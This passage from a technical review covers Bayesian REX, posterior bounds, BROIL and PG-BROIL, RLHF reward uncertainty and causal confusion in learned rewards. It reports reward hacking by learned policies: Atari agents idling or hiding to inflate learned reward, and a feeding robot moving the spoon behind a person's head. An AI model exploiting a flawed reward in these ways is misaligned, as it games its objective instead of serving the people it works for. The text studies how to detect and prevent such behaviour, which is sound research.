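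| Behaviour in Space Invaders | True score | Steps survived | Bound, whole run | Bound, first 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play well | 515 | 1,225 | 89.2 | 22.8 |
| Shoot only two columns of aliens | 315 | 728 | 25.9 | 15.0 |
| Fire rapidly without dodging | 210 | 638 | 18.6 | 17.1 |
| Shoot the player's own shelters | 80 | 712 | 20.6 | 13.3 |
| Hide behind a shelter | 0 | 938 | 39.0 | 13.8 |
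| Fire but avoid hitting aliens | 0 | 867 | 29.9 | 11.3 |
| Dodge without shooting | 0 | 722 | 19.8 | 11.9 |
| Seek out enemy bullets | 0 | 266 | −13.2 | – |

Over whole runs, hiding ranked second and missing on purpose third. Over the first 600 steps, the three behaviours with the highest scores also had the three highest bounds. So the learned reward reflects hits, but differences in survival time can outweigh them. Comparing runs of equal length is a simple safeguard, though it discards real differences in how long a player lasts.

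### Ensembles and dropout

Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX with two ways to estimate uncertainty that require less computation. The first was an ensemble of five T-REX networks, trained from different starting weights and on different clips from the demonstrations. The second was Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, which trains one network while randomly switching off half of its last-layer weights, then makes predictions with 50 random selections of those weights. The counts below are based on their results for the five games.

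| Method | Games in which No-Op's bound is below all four checkpoints' | Games in which the bounds order A to D correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian REX | 3 | 4 |
| T-REX ensemble | 5 | 1 |
| MC dropout | 2 | 5 |

The ensemble rejected No-Op every time, but it also rejected good policies. In Breakout, it ranked the checkpoints in exactly the reverse order. In Space Invaders, it gave the mean-reward policy, which scored 1,144, a bound below No-Op's. Each network supplies a fifth of the predictions, so the 5th percentile mostly reflects the network with the lowest predictions, whose errors grow with the length of the run.

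Dropout had the opposite weakness. It ranked the checkpoints correctly but gave No-Op a bound of 10,478.5 in Seaquest, against 214.2 for D. It also ranked No-Op above every checkpoint in Enduro, where No-Op does not produce longer episodes. Brown and colleagues pointed out a theoretical problem: dropout's spread does not shrink towards zero as data accumulate, so it may not measure uncertainty due to lack of data.

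Bayesian REX is the most balanced of the three, but other differences between the tests confound the comparison. For the ensemble and dropout, the percentile covers returns from single runs, so it reflects chance in the game as well as uncertainty about the reward. No-Op ran for 99,994 steps in their Breakout tests and 7,000 in Bayesian REX's. The dropout network also trained without the self-supervised tasks, so some of the difference may come from the features. The alternatives were less reliable as rewards for training new policies. Dropout reached 7,243 in Beam Rider, better than either version of Bayesian REX, and the ensemble was slightly ahead in Space Invaders, but both scored 0 in Seaquest.

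### What the 95% means

The formal definition requires a bound that holds for the true reward function with a probability of at least 95%. Bayesian REX computes the level that the policy's return exceeds under 95% of the posterior, which depends on more assumptions. This bound would hold 95% of the time, averaged over true reward functions drawn from the prior, if the rankings came from the Bradley-Terry model with the assumed β and each posterior were sampled exactly. For one fixed reward function, the bound may be too high more or less often than 5% of the time.

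This agreement depends on every part of the model. The true reward must be a weighted sum of the learned features, or no sample will represent it, and the prior must not exclude it. The likelihood must describe how the rankings arose, including how often they are wrong, and the MCMC chain must have explored the whole posterior. The 5th percentile also depends partly on the conventions chosen for β and the feature scale, since multiplying all the features by ten would have the same effect on the likelihood as raising β from 1 to 10.

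The Atari experiments could not measure coverage, the proportion of cases in which the true value lies on the correct side of the bound. Rankings do not reveal the units of the true reward, so a bound of 7.9 for a Beam Rider policy cannot be checked against the policy's score of 481. Brown and colleagues therefore recommended the bounds mainly for comparing policies. Their results test how well the bounds rank policies, but a claim of 95% confidence requires a test of coverage.

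Coverage is easier to test in small problems with known rewards. Brown and Niekum found 98% coverage in their grid worlds, which rose to 100% with the 0.99 value-at-risk bound. Coverage was lower when the evaluation policy was poor and there was only one demonstration. With nine demonstrations, it stayed above 95% even for policies that chose the wrong action in more than three quarters of the states.

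*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh and Brown, 2022) used such bounds to decide when a robot has seen enough demonstrations. It measured a policy's loss as a fraction of a random policy's loss, so 0 means optimal and 1 means no better than random. The reward's units cancel out, which makes it possible to check the bound against the true loss.

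Their method also corrects for the finite number of posterior samples, as Brown and Niekum's original bound did but Bayesian REX does not. If N samples are independent, the number that fall below the true α-quantile of the loss follows a binomial distribution with mean Nα and variance Nα(1 − α). Instead of the sample in position Nα, the method therefore takes the one in position

j = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉,

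where z is about 1.645 for 95% confidence in the quantile itself. For the 9,750 samples of Bayesian REX, the equivalent lower bound on return would use the 453rd lowest value rather than the 488th, a small change. With only 100 samples it would use the second lowest instead of the fifth. MCMC samples are correlated, so 9,750 of them may carry the information of far fewer independent ones, and the formula does not allow for this.

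Trinh and Brown reported that in tests on 5-by-5 grid worlds and a driving simulator, the bounds held in at least 95% of cases at every stopping threshold they tried. A later version of the work added a study with 11 participants, whose demonstrations were suboptimal 14% of the time in the grid world and 8% in the driving task. The participants rated the resulting policies 4.31 and 4.15 out of 5 on average. These ratings are encouraging, but they don't measure how often the bounds hold.

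These results only partly address the doubts about Bayesian REX. They show that posterior quantiles can be reliable when the learner knows the right features and can compute an optimal policy for every sampled reward, but Bayesian REX has neither advantage in Atari.

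## Optimising against the posterior and testing its assumptions, 2020 to 2026

Bayesian REX trains each policy on the mean or MAP reward and uses the rest of the posterior only to check the finished policy. A policy can therefore score well throughout training even if its return would be very low under several plausible reward functions. Later methods include uncertainty about the reward in the training objective. They still depend on good features, a well-mixed MCMC chain and accurate preferences, which Brown and colleagues listed as assumptions in 2020.

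### Training for the worst cases

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, gave two main reasons not to train the policy with the highest 0.05-VaR. Finding that policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Value at risk also does not measure how low returns fall below the 5th percentile. Two policies can have the same 0.05-VaR even if one returns −10 under the worst 4% of reward functions and the other returns −10,000.

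Their method, BROIL, uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome within the tail. At α = 0.95, CVaR is the mean return over the worst 5% of the posterior. With the 9,750 samples of Bayesian REX, it averages roughly the 488 lowest returns. BROIL looks for the policy π that maximises

λ · E[ρ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[ρ(π, R)],

where ρ(π, R) is the policy's expected return under R, and R varies over the posterior. At λ = 1 this is the same as optimising the mean reward, and at λ = 0 only the tail counts.

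In the invented game of hits and survival, the idle policy has a mean return of 21 and the honest policy 4.9. The worst 5% of the posterior falls entirely on the candidate reward that penalises survival, so the idle policy's CVaR is −30 and the honest policy's is 1.6. At λ = 0.5, the honest policy scores 3.2 and the idle one −4.5, but the idle policy scores higher when λ is above about 0.66. The demonstrations do not determine λ, so a person has to decide how much caution the task needs.

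BROIL solves this problem by linear programming when the states are few enough to list and the transition probabilities are known. It describes a policy by its occupancies, the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. The return under any reward function is a weighted sum of the occupancies. To make CVaR fit the same framework, BROIL writes it as

CVaR_α[X] = max over σ of ( σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α) ).

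This formula takes a threshold σ and subtracts the average shortfall below it, multiplied by 1/(1 − α). For a continuous distribution, the best threshold is the value at risk, and the result is the mean of the tail. The linear program optimises σ and the occupancies together. It solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik illustrated the trade-off with a factory that must decide when to replace a machine's parts. Not replacing them costs little on average but risks very high costs, a risk that grows as the machine ages. They drew 2,000 cost functions from a prior and set α to 0.99. At λ = 1, the best policy never replaced anything. At λ = 0, it always replaced parts in the oldest of the machine's four states and sometimes in the two states before it.

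The cautious policy (λ = 0) can still behave unexpectedly. In a small grid world, the single demonstration suggested that red cells were worse than white ones, but not by how much. The policy took a shortcut through a red cell because white cells might also carry a penalty and the detour crossed more of them. It avoided red cells completely when the objective measured returns relative to the demonstrator's. Brown, Niekum and Petrik warned that BROIL does not guarantee safety and that its policies may not match a person's idea of safe behaviour.

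### Scaling up with policy gradients

The linear program cannot handle continuous states or unknown dynamics. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, therefore optimised the same objective by reinforcement learning. Their algorithm, PG-BROIL, repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the trajectories.
2. Compute the policy's average return under each sampled reward function.
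3. Try each of these returns as σ in the CVaR formula and keep the best.
4. Adjust the policy to raise a weighted sum of its returns. Reward functions under which the return is at most σ get a weight of λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α), and the others get λ.

At α = 0.95 and λ = 0.8, for example, the weights are 4.8 in the tail and 0.8 elsewhere. If the policy starts to exploit one reward function at the expense of another, the neglected one soon enters the tail and its weight rises sixfold. The method needs more computation than ordinary training but no extra runs in the environment.

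Javed and colleagues tested PG-BROIL on a simulated robot that should collect trash in a white area and stay out of the grey area around it. The reward features were being in the white area, being in the grey area, and picking up trash. Bayesian REX inferred the posterior from only three ranked pairs of demonstrations, and PG-BROIL then used it with λ = 0.8. The results are averages over ten training runs, with 100 test episodes of 100 steps each.

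| Method | Pieces of trash collected | Steps in grey area |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Maximum-likelihood reward | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Bayesian REX, mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 |

The preferred demonstrations tended to stay in the white area, so the mean reward function gave about as much reward for being there as for collecting trash, and an agent could earn a high reward by staying there. But many of the sampled reward functions gave the white area a negative weight, and PG-BROIL had to do well under those too. The table gives the result for the best λ that Javed and colleagues tried, which favours PG-BROIL, but the gap is large. In the Atari game Boxing, again with three preferences and three hand-made features, PG-BROIL averaged 23.9 points, and no other method averaged more than 1.7.

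Policies were harder to train at λ = 0, the most cautious setting. In a navigation task, that setting produced a policy with a lower mean return and a lower CVaR than λ = 0.2 did. Javed and colleagues left learning from raw pixels to future work, so it is unclear whether PG-BROIL would have prevented the hacks that Bayesian REX missed in Atari. In Seaquest, for example, optimising CVaR would have helped only if the worst 5% of the sampled reward functions penalised idling severely.

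### Averaging and pessimism in language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to fine-tune language models, also learns a reward from comparisons. A reward model scores each response, and training raises the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) worked out what should replace the score when the reward is uncertain.

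Let η be the strength of the penalty. If the reward r is known, the optimal policy multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(r/η) and then normalises. One Bayesian approach averages this factor over the possible values of r, which is equivalent to training on an effective reward of

η log E[exp(r/η)].

Because the exponential curves upwards, high possible rewards raise the average more than low ones reduce it. For instance, if the reward is equally likely to be 0 or 2 and η is 1, the effective reward is 1.43, while the mean is 1. If two responses have the same mean reward and normally distributed uncertainty, the policy therefore favours the more uncertain one. This is the opposite of what is needed to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model.

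The pessimistic version imagines an adversary who can shift probability towards low rewards but pays a price that grows with the size of the shift. The effective reward becomes

−η log E[exp(−r/η)],

which is 0.57 in the example. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², the two rules give μ + s²/(2η) and μ − s²/(2η). Being Bayesian about the reward therefore offers no protection against reward hacking by itself. Ramachandran and Amir's rule of optimising the mean reward lies between the two and ignores the variance.

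Hahami and colleagues presented no experiments, but Javed and colleagues had already tried the same pessimistic formula in PG-BROIL, where it performed much like CVaR. PG-BROIL evaluates a whole policy under one reward function at a time, whereas Hahami and colleagues' RLHF rule penalises each response separately, even if no single reward function would make all the responses bad. The RLHF rule can therefore be more cautious than the posterior warrants.

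In 2025, Chittepu and colleagues introduced HC-RLHF, another approach to safety in RLHF, which puts a confidence bound on harm. It trains a separate cost model to score how harmful a response is and fine-tunes the language model under a deliberately strict limit on cost. It then uses held-out data to check whether an upper confidence bound on the average cost is within the real limit. The bound covers the error from testing on a finite sample, but it assumes the cost model's scores are correct, so it leaves out any mistakes that model made in learning what people consider harmful. The bound in Bayesian REX instead allows for uncertainty about the reward, but not for the error in estimating a policy's feature counts from 100 runs.

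### Missing and misleading features

A cautious objective can guard only against reward functions that the posterior contains. In another experiment by Javed and colleagues, a robot arm had to reach a target near a region of unknown value. The reward had one feature for the target and one for the region. None of the demonstrations entered the region, so the region's weight varied between −1 and 1 across the posterior. The mean weight was positive, and the arm trained on the mean reward spent 13.5 of 200 steps in the region. The arm trained with PG-BROIL spent 1.7 steps there and slightly more time at the target.

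Here the posterior could represent uncertainty about the region because the region had its own feature. Suppose instead that the true reward is w·φ(s) + v·ψ(s), and the embedding contains φ but not ψ. Two trajectories with the same feature counts Φ then have the same return, w·Φ, under every sampled w. The posterior assigns probability 1 to their being equally good, however much they differ in ψ. More comparisons make this worse, because they narrow the posterior around the weights that best reproduce the rankings without ψ.

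*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) studied how often learned rewards fail in this and similar ways. Tien, He and colleagues trained neural networks on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person and scratching an itch. The trajectories came from an expert policy with varying amounts of random noise, and the true reward determined which trajectory in each comparison was preferred. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

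| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The poor policies were due at least partly to the learned reward, which in all three tasks was higher for the policy that often failed than for the one that usually succeeded. In the feeding task, for example, most demonstrations approached the person's mouth from the front. The network learned to reward the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of the distance between them, so moving the spoon behind the person's head scored better than feeding them.

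Irrelevant features caused some of the failures. In the reaching task, faster rotation of the arm happened to correlate slightly with higher reward in the training data, and the policy learned to fold the arm and spin. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint angles and velocities greatly improved the results. It did not help in the feeding task, where the true reward used the misleading feature.

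To study missing information, Tien and colleagues hid some of the inputs that determined the true reward in the feeding task, including what happened to the food. The success rate of policies trained on the learned reward fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth, but it spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time with the same restricted inputs, so the drop occurred because the reward model lacked the hidden information, not because the policy did.

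Having the right information in the input was not always enough either. The scratching reward depended on a combination of contact, movement and force, all of which the network could observe. Adding a feature that directly indicated a successful scratch fixed the learned reward, but more data and larger networks did not. This is a particular concern for Bayesian REX because its final layer can only compute a weighted sum of features, so the frozen layers before it must already combine the inputs into something like "scratched".

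Tien and colleagues tested single reward functions, so their results do not show how many of these failures a posterior would have detected. A posterior might have detected the spinning arm, since the demonstrations gave only weak evidence about rotation speed. It could not have represented the difference between a full spoon and an empty one when the food was hidden.

Errors in the preferences also made policies much worse, even though accuracy on unseen comparisons remained high. Tien and colleagues found this by simulating a person who makes random mistakes according to the Bradley-Terry model, which the learner also assumed. In one experiment, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong, but adding more data with the same error rate made the policy worse. The Atari experiments with Bayesian REX used correct rankings throughout, so they did not test the effect of such errors.

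### Last-layer posteriors in 2026

Two recent comparisons tested posteriors over a network's last layer against other ways to measure uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), by researchers at ETH Zurich, covers reward models for language. Its Bayesian linear head has the same structure as Bayesian REX: a frozen language model turns a prompt and response into an embedding z, and the reward is a weighted sum θ·z. Instead of running MCMC, it finds the most probable θ and fits a normal distribution around it, a method known as the Laplace approximation. The uncertainty of a reward is then

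u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z),

where H grows as the training data cover more directions in the embedding space. Responses unlike anything in the comparisons therefore tend to get a large u. To save computation, the researchers used a simplified H that depends on which responses people compared but not on which ones they preferred. As a result, contradictory preferences do not increase the uncertainty.

The researchers compared this Bayesian linear head with ensembles and dropout, using three training datasets and language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each method predicted an interval for each response's reward, and the researchers counted a prediction about two responses as confident if their intervals did not overlap. Their main score favoured confident correct predictions and penalised confident wrong ones. The Bayesian head scored best in most settings, but an ensemble of small networks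 beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset.

The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian head did well on models already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. On general-purpose language models, it did worse than methods that also adapted the deeper layers. This supports the view that a last-layer posterior is limited by the quality of the features beneath it. By comparison, Bayesian REX used only 12 demonstrations for each Atari game.

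The intervals in *RewardUQ* also do not represent a fixed probability, such as 95%. They extend half a standard deviation to each side for the Bayesian head, and two standard deviations for the small-network ensemble and dropout. The researchers did not train any policies on the rewards. This is a notable gap because the reward models of Tien and colleagues did well on held-out comparisons but failed when used to train policies.

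Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, studied active learning, in which the learner chooses which comparison to ask for next and so needs an updated posterior after every answer. Their method, PreferenceEKF, represents uncertainty along 200 directions in the space of all the network's weights, so the earlier layers can vary as well as the last. It keeps a normal distribution over these directions and updates it with an extended Kalman filter, which needs only the newest answer.

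They tested PreferenceEKF on 12 control tasks with 60 queries each and simulated preferences, of which roughly 5% to 15% were wrong. One of the baselines ran MCMC on the last layer, as Bayesian REX does, and took 780.2 minutes, compared with 12.1 for PreferenceEKF. This baseline reran MCMC after each of the 60 answers, so the result suggests that the approach becomes slow when a person keeps supplying new preferences. Bayesian REX runs MCMC only once, on a single batch of rankings, so the result does not show that it is slow at its original task.

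Zhou and Biyik measured how much probability each method gave to the correct answers in unseen comparisons as learning progressed. Last-layer MCMC did nearly as well as PreferenceEKF, whose slight lead could be due to chance (p = 0.064). PreferenceEKF clearly beat an ensemble, dropout and a Laplace approximation. Adding uncertainty about the earlier layers therefore brought little measurable benefit, at least in tasks where the network received a compact description of the state instead of images. PreferenceEKF also had the lowest calibration error, meaning its stated probabilities came closest to the observed frequencies, but this test covered only one task and three training runs.

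Policies trained on each method's learned reward performed about equally well, and either matched or did slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. This is a mild test of reward hacking, however, because the policies learned from a fixed dataset and could not search the environment for new exploits. When Zhou and Biyik used preferences from crowdsourced human raters, none of the methods predicted unseen answers well, which they attributed to differences between the raters. Bayesian REX likewise assumes that one reward function explains all the rankings, so rankings from people who disagree about the goal violate this assumption even if each person answers carefully.

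Rankings are also no longer the only way to obtain a posterior for Atari games. The Q-based variational method of Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues keeps the older likelihood, which requires a good model of how the demonstrator chooses actions but no rankings.
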